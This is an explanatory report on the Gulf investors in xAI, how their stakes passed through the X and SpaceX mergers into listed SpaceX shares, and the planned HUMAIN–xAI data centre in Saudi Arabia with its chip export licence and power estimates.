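# xAI's Gulf investors and its planned data centre in Saudi Arabia

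## Who the Gulf investors are

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes the Grok models and is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in an all-share deal, which turned xAI shares into SpaceX shares. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, in what Nair (2026), in *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince’s fortune*, called the largest listing of all time.

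By then investors from the Gulf had put billions of dollars into xAI. The four most important are Kingdom Holding and HUMAIN from Saudi Arabia, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and MGX from Abu Dhabi. All four have ties to a government, but of quite different kinds. A smaller investor, the Oman Investment Authority, is a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). It joined QIA and Kingdom Holding in xAI's Series C funding round of December 2024, according to Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company invested directly in SpaceX years before the merger, in 2020 according to Nair and in 2022 according to Hancock.

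### Kingdom Holding

Of the four, Kingdom Holding is the closest to an ordinary private investor. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family, founded the company, which lists him as its chairman. Its shares have traded on the Saudi exchange since 2007, but the prince owns 78.13% and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 16.87%, leaving 5% for other shareholders. The PIF bought its 625 million shares from the prince in May 2022 for 5.6 billion riyals ($1.5 billion), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Acquires 16.8% of Kingdom Holding Company*. The split was the same when the company published its 2025 results, according to Zawya's *Saudi Kingdom Holding FY 2025 net profit soars 73%*.

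Formally, the Saudi state is a minority shareholder in Kingdom Holding through its sovereign wealth fund, PIF, and Prince Alwaleed can outvote it on any ordinary matter. It is less certain how freely he could use that majority against the government's wishes. Trends MENA's *Al-Waleed to sell 16.87 percent of his firm to Saudi sovereign fund* recounts that the Saudi authorities detained him in a crackdown in 2017 and that he struggled afterwards to recover his political and financial standing. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF, so the minority shareholder is in effect the kingdom's leadership. Kingdom Holding also does business with PIF, and in April 2026 it agreed to buy 70% of the football club Al-Hilal from the fund, according to its *1Q 2026 Earnings Release* (2026).

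The xAI stake arguably began as the prince's own bet rather than an investment on the state's behalf. He had owned Twitter shares since 2011, and he kept them through Musk's takeover in 2022 after first publicly rejecting Musk's offer as too low. PIF and Musk had been on bad terms since 2018, when Musk tried to take Tesla private and thought the fund had not backed him openly enough. Gulf Times' *Saudi Prince Alwaleed sees wealth soar as SpaceX bet pays off* (2026) quotes a text message from Musk to PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan: "I'm sorry, but we cannot work together." The prince and Kingdom Holding bought into xAI over two rounds in 2024, and HUMAIN did not invest until 2026.

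Kingdom Holding has no known stake in a rival AI lab. The rest of its portfolio is in older industries, and its *Key investments* lists a Saudi bank, the hotel groups Four Seasons and Accor, and a property developer in Jeddah. Its SpaceX stake is worth more than any of these. By Nair's figures, the SpaceX shares made up roughly half of Kingdom Holding's market value at the June 2026 listing. The prince also holds a separate stake in his own name.

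### HUMAIN

HUMAIN, by contrast, belongs entirely to the Saudi state. PIF launched it in May 2025, just before President Trump's visit to the region, with the crown prince as chairman. It combined existing state AI businesses, including Aramco Digital, the AI unit of the national oil company, and the Saudi Company for AI, which PIF had created in 2021. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco Digital, according to a 2025 Semafor interview with him.

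Aramco took longer to become a shareholder in HUMAIN. In October 2025 it signed a non-binding term sheet with PIF for a "significant minority stake" (Zawya, *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake*). On 1 November 2026, PIF and Aramco announced that Aramco had acquired 49% and that PIF kept 51%. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, according to the press release reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco, so the deal did not give HUMAIN an independent owner.

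That may change. Amin wants to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 the company was also seeking outside investors for a $2.5 billion data centre fund. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) quoted Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, who connected the listing plan to pressure from PIF on its companies to draw less on state money.

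Relations between PIF and Musk had improved by the time HUMAIN bought into xAI in early 2026. Musk had appeared by video at Saudi Arabia's main investment conference in 2024, with al-Rumayyan in the front row. xAI is HUMAIN's only reported holding among the frontier labs. In November 2025 HUMAIN agreed to build xAI a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. It also develops its own language models, including ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic, so it competes with xAI in a small way.

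### The Qatar Investment Authority

QIA is the most conventional of the four, a sovereign wealth fund that Qatar established in 2005. Its purpose is to protect and grow the country's financial assets and diversify the economy, according to w.media's *QIA invests in Anthropic as part of US$ 13 billion fundraise*. It managed more than $580 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, spent most of his early years at the fund working in the Americas, according to a September 2025 news report that Bumfrey (2025) reposted.

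QIA is owned by the Qatari state, so it lacks the separation between owner and government that exists at Kingdom Holding. It has a reputation among the companies it backs for leaving them alone, at least according to one of them. Ping Wu, chief executive of the customer service startup Cresta, called the fund "patient, permanent capital" in the report that Bumfrey reposted. Wu had just taken QIA's money and was unlikely to criticise it, and Cresta's business is much less sensitive than a frontier lab's.

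QIA has backed Musk's companies X, xAI (from late 2024) and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. It has invested more steadily in Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models. It joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, its $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. QIA is not among the known Gulf shareholders in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

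### MGX

Abu Dhabi launched the company MGX in 2024 to invest in AI and related technology. Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, the emirate's AI conglomerate. Executives of both sit on its board. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi came from Mubadala to run MGX, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s 2nd board meeting of 2025* (2025) lists him as chief executive and managing director.

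MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. He was still chairman in October 2026, when he led a board meeting that discussed the company's SpaceX shares, according to the state news agency text in 24.ae's *برئاسة طحنون بن زايد.. مجلس إدارة "إم جي إكس" يناقش استثماراتها* (2026). The UAE's national security adviser therefore oversees a portfolio that includes a US defence contractor.

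Some of the money MGX manages comes from outside Abu Dhabi. Its first fund closed in 2026 with $49 billion of commitments, and Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported interest from institutional and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Investors outside the UAE therefore have a stake in how its investments perform, even though Abu Dhabi's institutions run the firm.

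MGX has stakes in all three American labs that Gulf states have backed. It took part in xAI's $20 billion round. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment there, according to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). At Anthropic it co-led the $30 billion round, joined the $65 billion one and bought more shares when the company listed in November 2026. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put MGX's unrealised profit on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November. Anthropic at first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds but later reversed that decision, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

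Holding stakes in three direct competitors looks like a conflict of interest. Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities* reports the MGX investment chief's answer that the three are in different businesses, with OpenAI ahead among consumers, Anthropic among companies and xAI in robotics. This is somewhat oversimplified, since all three labs sell general-purpose models and compete for many of the same customers. Still, it makes sense as a reason to own all three if an investor cannot tell which will win.

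MGX is also connected with xAI through a data centre partnership. In September 2024 MGX set up an investment partnership with Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and BlackRock's subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners to pay for AI data centres and the power they need. The partners hoped to raise $30 billion from investors, and up to $100 billion including borrowing. On 19 March 2025 BlackRock (2025) announced that xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia would join, and the venture took the name AI Infrastructure Partnership. A later BlackRock announcement lists xAI among the "technology partners", separately from the founders and from the Kuwait Investment Authority, which joined as a financial investor. The partnership is non-exclusive, so xAI's membership does not oblige it to use the data centres the partnership funds.

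### Why these states buy into AI labs

Profit is the most obvious reason to invest, and the gain on Anthropic shows how large it can be. At MGX's first board meeting of 2026, Sheikh Tahnoon pointed to growing evidence of revenue and productivity gains in industries that use AI (Sharjah24, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026*, 2026). In a statement on the day of the round, QIA (2026) said it had bought more Anthropic shares because it was confident in the company's agents and code-writing models. According to the report that Bumfrey reposted, QIA was interested in xAI partly because Musk could draw on data from X and Tesla. Gulf funds have been wrong about technology before. In 2017, PIF and Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which later backed WeWork, an office company that went bankrupt.

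Besides returns, the Gulf states want an industry to live on when oil brings in less, and they have set very high targets. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and the UAE is aiming for 40% by 2031. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, said the HUMAIN deal was "laying the foundation for localising the AI industry". Qatar also has a state AI company, Qai. Its aims are to run AI infrastructure at home and abroad, attract talent and form partnerships with technology companies, according to the Government Communications Office's *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*.

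A minority stake in a Californian lab does little for any of this unless the lab brings some of its work to the Gulf, and HUMAIN makes that a condition of investing. Amin said in 2026 that the company doesn't do "passive investments" and would invest only in firms that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the country. HUMAIN has a commercial reason to set this condition, because its data centres depend on foreign tenants, and frontier labs are among the largest. Only about 1% of its customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia in 2025, according to Semafor's interview.

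Qatar also has its relationship with Washington to consider. It has pledged to invest $500 billion in the United States, and Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) counted QIA's purchases of Anthropic and xAI shares towards that pledge.

US export policy matters to all of them because American firms design most of the advanced chips that AI needs, and the US government decides who abroad may buy them. Semafor called access to those chips one of the main hurdles to HUMAIN's growth. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more favoured export category, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia had no such status in September. Mohammed Soliman, of the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that both G42 and HUMAIN "want to stay within the American AI ecosystem" and that bringing in outside capital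 was a way to do it.

Soliman was talking about outside investment in Gulf companies, whereas the stakes in xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are Gulf investments abroad. Those stakes are less closely linked to chips, because a shareholding in a lab carries no right to buy processors. But xAI can give HUMAIN a well-known American customer for the chips it asks to import, which probably makes its discussions with the officials who grant the licences easier.

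## How the investments were made and became SpaceX shares

Prince Alwaleed's SpaceX shares began as an investment in Twitter. In December 2011, he and Kingdom Holding announced that they had invested a combined $300 million in Twitter, which was still private (Kingdom Holding Company, *Prince Alwaleed & Kingdom Holding Co. Make a $300 Million Investment*, 2011). Twitter probably received none of the money, because Primack (2011) reported in *Twitter doesn’t really raise money from Saudi prince* that this was a secondary deal, meaning that they bought existing shares from other holders.

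Kingdom Holding later gave a much lower figure for the 2011 investment, putting it at $130 million in December 2025, according to the business publication MEED (2026). It isn't clear why the two figures differ. The difference has little effect on Kingdom Holding's own returns, because most of the money was the prince's. The company itself spent $50 million on Twitter shares in 2011 and another $50 million in 2015, according to *من تويتر إلى SpaceX* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah.

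By October 2015 the prince held 30.1 million Twitter shares and Kingdom Holding held 4.85 million. Fortune (2015), citing a US regulatory filing, reported that their combined stake was worth about $1 billion and made up just over 5% of the company.

The total was almost the same when Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, or $54.20 a share. Instead of taking cash, the prince and Kingdom Holding moved almost 35 million shares into the new parent company, which made them its second-largest investor, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*. At Musk's price, those shares were worth about $1.89 billion. They kept their existing stake and gave Musk no new cash, though this is often described as an investment in the takeover.

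Asharq Al-Awsat attributes the whole stake to Kingdom Holding. But if the 2015 split still applied, the prince personally owned about 86% of the stake, worth $1.63 billion, and Kingdom Holding owned the rest, worth about $260 million. QIA also backed the takeover, so it owned part of X before xAI existed.

### The xAI funding rounds

xAI was at first a separate company from X, and Kingdom Holding had to buy its way in. It paid $400 million (1.5 billion riyals) in the Series B round of May 2024 and the same again in the Series C round of December 2024. Its stock exchange filing gave xAI's valuation as $25 billion in the first round and $45 billion in the second. The same money therefore bought much less the second time, about 0.9% of xAI compared with 1.6% in May, assuming that both valuations include the new money. QIA and the Oman Investment Authority joined in Series C, for sums that have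 not been made public.

The next reported investment is doubtful. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited an unnamed person familiar with the deal as saying that QIA and Prince Alwaleed, through Kingdom Holding, had joined a round of more than $10 billion. A second unnamed person said xAI also wanted to borrow $3.5 billion for data centres.

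Al-Eqtisadiah's breakdown of Kingdom Holding's spending on Musk's businesses gives some reason to doubt the company's part in this. The breakdown totals $900 million, including $100 million for Twitter shares and the $800 million it put into xAI in 2024, and lists no purchase in 2025. The September report may have described an early stage of the round that xAI completed in January after months of preparation.

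xAI announced that round, Series E, on 6 January 2026. It raised $20 billion, and QIA and MGX were among the named investors, along with Nvidia, Cisco's investment arm and the fund manager Fidelity. xAI gave no individual amounts and did not say how much of the $20 billion was debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). It is therefore impossible to work out what percentage of xAI either Gulf fund bought.

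### HUMAIN's $3 billion

HUMAIN was not among the investors xAI named in January. It disclosed its $3 billion investment on 18 February 2026, about two weeks after SpaceX took over xAI, and described it as part of Series E. If so, HUMAIN supplied 15% of the round. The investment was nearly four times what Kingdom Holding paid for its xAI shares in 2024.

The late disclosure has at least two possible explanations. xAI may have left HUMAIN off a list that was never meant to be complete, or HUMAIN may have invested after the announcement and before the merger. Either way, HUMAIN held xAI shares only briefly. According to Nair, HUMAIN said at the time that its holding would convert into SpaceX shares and called it a significant minority stake. The stake was roughly 1%, so "significant" overstates its size.

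HUMAIN became an xAI shareholder three months after it agreed to build the company's Saudi data centre.

The table gives the purchases in order. "Not disclosed" means that neither the investor nor the company has published the figure.

| Date | Transaction | Gulf investors named | Disclosed sum | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Purchase of Twitter shares | Prince Alwaleed, Kingdom Holding | $300 million combined ($130 million in a 2025 statement) | Not disclosed |
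| 2015 | Further Twitter shares | Prince Alwaleed, Kingdom Holding | $50 million by Kingdom Holding | Under $20 billion, implied by the size of the stake |
| 2022 | Musk's takeover of Twitter | Prince Alwaleed, Kingdom Holding, QIA | About $1.89 billion in shares kept by the prince and Kingdom Holding | $44 billion |
| May 2024 | xAI Series B | Kingdom Holding | $400 million | $25 billion |
| December 2024 | xAI Series C | Kingdom Holding, QIA, Oman Investment Authority | $400 million by Kingdom Holding; others not disclosed | $45 billion |
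| September 2025 | Reported xAI raise, unconfirmed | QIA, Kingdom Holding | Not disclosed | $200 billion, from an unnamed source |
| January 2026 | xAI Series E | QIA, MGX, HUMAIN (named in February) | $3 billion by HUMAIN; others not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### The two conversions

xAI took over X on 28 March 2025, and people who held shares in X became shareholders in xAI. The merged company was valued at $113 billion, according to MEED. For the prince this was a large change, since most of his personal stake had started out as Twitter shares. He now owned part of a frontier lab without having bought into one directly.

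The SpaceX merger of 2 February 2026 worked in the same way. It valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of a company worth $1.25 trillion. An investor with 1% of xAI, worth $2.5 billion, received 0.2% of the merged company, worth the same amount.

Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, classes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", so no independent buyer had agreed to the $250 billion price for xAI. The price of xAI relative to SpaceX mattered most to the Gulf investors. If the merger had valued xAI at $200 billion and SpaceX still at $1 trillion, xAI's shareholders would have received about 17% of the merged company rather than 20%. SpaceX as a whole has since gained a stock market price,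 but there has never been a separate one for xAI.

Kingdom Holding told the Saudi exchange that the new valuation from the merger would raise its net asset value by 11.6 billion riyals ($3.1 billion), according to Argaam's *KHC says xAI revaluation increases NAV by SAR 11.6B* (2026). At the end of March it valued the stake at 16.76 billion riyals ($4.47 billion) in its accounts, so the earlier book value must have been about 5.2 billion riyals. The merger roughly tripled that value before any of the shares had traded on an exchange.

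SpaceX split its stock five for one on 4 May 2026, giving every holder five times as many shares at a fifth of the price. All share counts below are post-split.

### The listing

SpaceX sold 555.6 million Class A shares in June at $135 each. These were all new shares, so the $75 billion went to the company and none of it to the Gulf investors. The sale gave those investors a market price for their own shares and, eventually, a way to sell them.

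The shares opened at $150 on 12 June and closed at $160.95. They reached $226 within days but had fallen back to about $162 by early July, according to Fortune (2026). They closed at $141.70 on 17 November and were trading at $131.29 on 4 December, below the offering price, according to the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026).

Kingdom Holding records changes in the value of the stake in a separate reserve, so these swings do not affect its reported profits. Kingdom Holding Company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports that net profit fell by 28% to 602 million riyals in the first half of 2026, even though the SpaceX stake had gained more than 10 billion riyals since the start of the year.

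### How large the stakes are

Kingdom Holding valued its SpaceX stake at $6.83 billion at the first-day closing price of $160.95, which implies 42.4 million shares. This matches the number the company reported, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026).

Kingdom Holding also said that it owned 0.34% of SpaceX. If 42.4 million shares were 0.34%, SpaceX had about 12.5 billion shares, which fits the period before the offering. The new shares raised the total to roughly 13.1 billion and reduced the stake to about 0.32%. Kingdom Holding seems to have allowed for this in advance. On 4 June it estimated that its shares would be worth 21.26 billion riyals ($5.67 billion) if SpaceX reached a value of $1.75 trillion, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO* (2026). That is also a stake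 of 0.32%. By November SpaceX had 13.58 billion shares, which reduced the stake to 0.31% without any sale by Kingdom Holding.

Prince Alwaleed personally held a further 0.29% before the listing, or about 36 million shares. Eye of Riyadh's *Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed’s combined stake in SpaceX may top $10.6B* (2026) gives the combined stake as 0.63%, worth $8.32 billion at the merger valuation of $1.25 trillion. In February Kingdom Holding had valued the combined holdings at $9.2 billion. The later figure of $8.32 billion is more reliable because it fits the share count. Kingdom Holding's accounts valued its 42.4 million shares at about $105 each at the end of March, and at that price the two holdings together are worth about $8.3 billion. However, 0.63% of $1.25 trillion is only $7.9 billion, so Kingdom Holding probably based the percentage on a larger share count than the valuation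 did.

The prince's SpaceX shares probably come mainly from his investment in Twitter, and Kingdom Holding's mainly from its investment in xAI. The prince owned most of the Twitter shares the two held in 2015, and Kingdom Holding made the two xAI purchases in 2024.

HUMAIN has disclosed what it paid but not how many shares it received, so its stake has to be estimated. Its $3 billion investment was 1.2% of xAI's $250 billion valuation. xAI made up a fifth of the merged company, so HUMAIN's share of that company is about 0.24%.

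This estimate depends on some assumptions:

- HUMAIN spent the whole $3 billion on ordinary xAI shares and none of it on debt.
- It paid the same price per share that the merger later put on xAI.
- xAI issued no significant number of new shares between HUMAIN's purchase and the merger.

The price is the least certain of these, because xAI did not publish a valuation for Series E. If HUMAIN bought at the $200 billion valuation reported in September, its $3 billion bought 1.5% of xAI, which would have become about 0.3% of the merged company.

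At the price in Kingdom Holding's accounts, $105 a share, the main estimate of $3 billion equals about 28.5 million shares. That is 0.21% of SpaceX's share count in November, slightly less than the 0.24% from the simple calculation, because the company has issued more shares since.

The sizes of QIA's and MGX's stakes are unknown. Hancock (2026), in *SpaceX IPO means more to the Gulf than you might expect*, wrote before the listing that the Gulf sovereign funds' holdings were below the reporting thresholds. The holdings could still be large, because US prospectuses generally name only holders of more than 5% of a class of shares. In a company worth $1.77 trillion, a fund could own tens of billions of dollars of stock without reaching that level.

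### PIF's own shares

The largest Gulf stake of known size belongs to PIF, which controls HUMAIN, and did not appear in any of the xAI rounds. PIF reported 154.1 million SpaceX shares in its own name on 30 September 2026, then worth $23.25 billion. This was about 1.1% of SpaceX and 80% of PIF's portfolio of US-listed shares, according to *Saudi Arabia's Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026).

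How PIF got these shares is unconfirmed. It reportedly owned just under 1% of SpaceX before the listing and discussed becoming an anchor investor, one that commits to a large purchase in advance. One per cent of the company was then about 125 million shares, so around 30 million are unexplained. PIF may have bought them in the offering. But 30 million is also close to HUMAIN's estimated holding, and PIF may be counting its subsidiary's shares as its own. If so, adding PIF's and HUMAIN's stakes together would count those shares twice.

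### Current values and sales

At $131.29, the price during trading on 4 December 2026, the known and estimated stakes were worth the following.

| Investor | SpaceX shares | Share of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 154.1 million | 1.1% | $20.2 billion |
| Kingdom Holding | 42.4 million | 0.31% | $5.6 billion |
| Prince Alwaleed, personally | About 36 million (estimate) | 0.27% | $4.7 billion |
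| HUMAIN | About 28.5 million (estimate) | 0.21% | $3.7 billion |
| QIA | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| MGX | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The values assume that the investors still hold the shares they had at the last known count, which was 30 September for PIF and 30 June for Kingdom Holding. Kingdom Holding's stake would then be worth about six times the $900 million it invested, and HUMAIN's would be worth about a quarter more than it invested. These gains are unrealised, and a $10 fall in the share price would cut the value of Kingdom Holding's stake by more than $400 million.

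No Gulf investor is known to have sold SpaceX shares since the listing. Kingdom Holding still had all 42.4 million of its shares at the end of June, and PIF's count did not change between June and September. This is weak evidence that they plan to keep their shares, at least for Kingdom Holding, whose shares are under a lock-up. The lock-up bans sales for up to 180 days after the listing, with some early releases that depend on SpaceX's results and share price. The full period ends on 9 December 2026, so the first filings to show what Kingdom Holding does with unrestricted shares will come in 2027. QIA and MGX could sell part of their undisclosed holdings without outsiders noticing.

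The shares may be converted again. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, confirmed on 3 December that she was leading a committee to assess a merger with SpaceX, though the two companies had not reached an agreement. If they merge through an exchange of shares, as xAI and SpaceX did, the Gulf investors could also end up owning part of Tesla.

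## The Saudi data centre plan

HUMAIN and xAI have a framework agreement to build data centres in Saudi Arabia. Musk announced it on 19 November 2025 at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, alongside Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The main site would run on Nvidia chips and have a capacity of at least 500 megawatts (MW). That is more than the combined capacity of all the data centres operating in Saudi Arabia in early 2026, which was 467 MW according to official figures that Hancock cites. The project's location was not publicly known as of early December 2026.

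### The terms

HUMAIN's press release (2025) said that the two companies would "jointly develop" a network of data centres around the 500 MW flagship, which would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States. Musk told the forum that the first phase would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). xAI's announcement, *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), includes no capacity figure.

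Both companies said they would design, build and operate the sites together, so it's unclear from the announcements who does what. Huang was a little clearer on Nvidia's earnings call that day, when he described HUMAIN as hosting xAI (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). Hosting fits HUMAIN's wider business of building data centres and leasing them to cloud and AI companies. HUMAIN will therefore most likely build and own the site and rent it to xAI, but xAI could also buy its own chips and put them in HUMAIN's building, or the two could share ownership.

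The companies have not published:

- the location or the construction timetable
- the cost, or how they would divide it
- who would own the building and who would own the chips
- how much capacity xAI must rent, for how long, and whether it could cancel.

The rental commitment matters most to HUMAIN. If xAI has not promised to rent a minimum amount, HUMAIN could spend billions of dollars on a building and then have to find another tenant.

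HUMAIN described the plan slightly differently when it disclosed its stake in xAI in February 2026, saying the two companies had committed to develop more than 500 MW of "data center and compute infrastructure", according to Zawya's *HUMAIN backs xAI with $3bln Series E investment*. The change may only be loose drafting, but the new wording would let HUMAIN count capacity at several smaller sites towards the total.

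### Grok across the country

Under the agreement, the companies also plan to deploy xAI's Grok models throughout Saudi Arabia and build them into HUMAIN ONE, HUMAIN's platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). xAI promised a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private organisation in the kingdom, and Musk called the plan the first deployment of Grok across an entire country.

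Neither company named a ministry or business that had agreed to use Grok, or gave a price or start date. In February HUMAIN still described the deployment as a commitment. It is also unclear whether xAI would adapt Grok for Saudi use. According to Kahn, HUMAIN designed its own Arabic model, ALLaM, to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics, and a government customer might well want Grok to do the same.

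This part of the deal doesn't depend on the data centre. xAI could serve Saudi users from the United States, though government bodies might insist on keeping their data in the kingdom.

### The export licence

Doubts about whether the US government would license the chips for Saudi Arabia had held up the xAI agreement, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*.

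The licence came on the same day as the agreement. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. HUMAIN may have bought far fewer.

Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department has not published. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the wider agreements between the governments include terms to stop sensitive technology from reaching hostile countries. HUMAIN has publicly promised not to buy equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei.

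American worries about HUMAIN mostly concern China. Kahn mentions Saudi Arabia's defence technology agreements with Beijing and says Aramco has talked openly about using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek. Aramco has since bought 49% of HUMAIN, which could make the next licence harder to get. However, running a Chinese model is a much smaller concern than letting a Chinese company use American chips, which nobody has publicly accused HUMAIN of doing.

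For now, G42 no longer needs a licence of this kind because the UAE has a new export status, Country Group A:5. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that only approved entities there can get AI chips without a licence. No other Middle Eastern country has the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

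The xAI site would need several times as many chips as HUMAIN's licence allows. HUMAIN would have to ask the US government for permission to buy more, while G42 could offer a tenant chips without waiting. Waiting is expensive because better chips soon replace the current ones. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) argued for a defined period between approval and delivery for this reason.

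SpaceX could also apply for a licence itself if it owned the chips. Chips licensed to SpaceX would presumably not count towards HUMAIN's 35,000. Microsoft and Oracle obtained approvals for projects in the UAE before G42 did, but SpaceX is not known to have applied.

### How many chips would fit

HUMAIN said in October 2026 that its most recent plan with Nvidia would add up to 84 MW of computing capacity with about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, which presumably includes some of the power for the surrounding equipment. At that rate, a 500 MW site would hold about 160,000 chips, and the 35,000 licensed chips would use about 110 MW.

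The result depends on the type of chip. The October plan allots 14 MW to 6,000 B300 chips, which are from the same Blackwell generation as the GB300, and 70 MW to 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips. That is about 2.3 kW per B300 chip and 3.3 kW per Vera Rubin chip. Soliman uses a lower figure of about 2 kW per chip, or roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW).

| Basis of the estimate | Power per chip | Chips in 500 MW | Power for 35,000 chips |
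|---|---|---|---|
| Soliman's figure | 2.0 kW | 250,000 | 70 MW |
| B300 chips in the October plan | 2.3 kW | 214,000 | 82 MW |
| Whole October plan | 3.1 kW | 161,000 | 109 MW |
| Vera Rubin chips in the October plan | 3.3 kW | 150,000 | 117 MW |

The current licence covers less than a quarter of the chips needed for the full site on any of these figures. It would cover the 50 MW first phase, which needs about 16,000 chips at the average rate.

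Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* gives a similar number, about 18,000 GB300 chips, for xAI's first cluster. Neither xAI nor HUMAIN mentioned this figure in its announcement. Nvidia and HUMAIN announced a supercomputer of the same size in May 2025, before the xAI deal. The figure may have been taken from that project by mistake, or HUMAIN may have meant to give xAI that supercomputer as its first phase.

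Another assumption is that all 500 MW would go to computing equipment, but data centres also need power for cooling. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra, asks the data centres it finances to aim for total power use of no more than 1.4 times what the computing equipment uses. If 500 MW is the total for the site and the ratio is 1.4, about 357 MW is left for computing, which would be enough for about 115,000 chips at the October plan's average power per chip.

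These estimates are all far below 600,000 chips, a figure often repeated in connection with the xAI site. That many chips would need almost 1.9 GW at 3.1 kW each, and even at Soliman's 2 kW they would need 1.2 GW, more than twice the planned capacity. The figure comes from a separate announcement, also in November 2025. According to EconoTimes, HUMAIN planned to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or other AI infrastructure products over three years, for use in both Saudi Arabia and the United States.

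HUMAIN's other projects could also use up the licence. The licence's limit is set in GB300 equivalents, so a more powerful chip should count as more than one. If a B300 counts as one, the 6,000 B300s in the October plan would leave 29,000 GB300 equivalents for the plan's 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. The plan would then exceed the limit if each Vera Rubin counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s, and HUMAIN would have nothing left for xAI without a new licence, unless some of its customers brought their own licences.

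### Power and money

On 8 November 2026 HUMAIN signed two loan agreements with Infra, worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). One, of up to $293 million, is for chips and covers about 25 MW of computing. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). HUMAIN has not disclosed how much it has drawn. The loans follow a non-binding framework from January, under which HUMAIN could borrow up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of capacity, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

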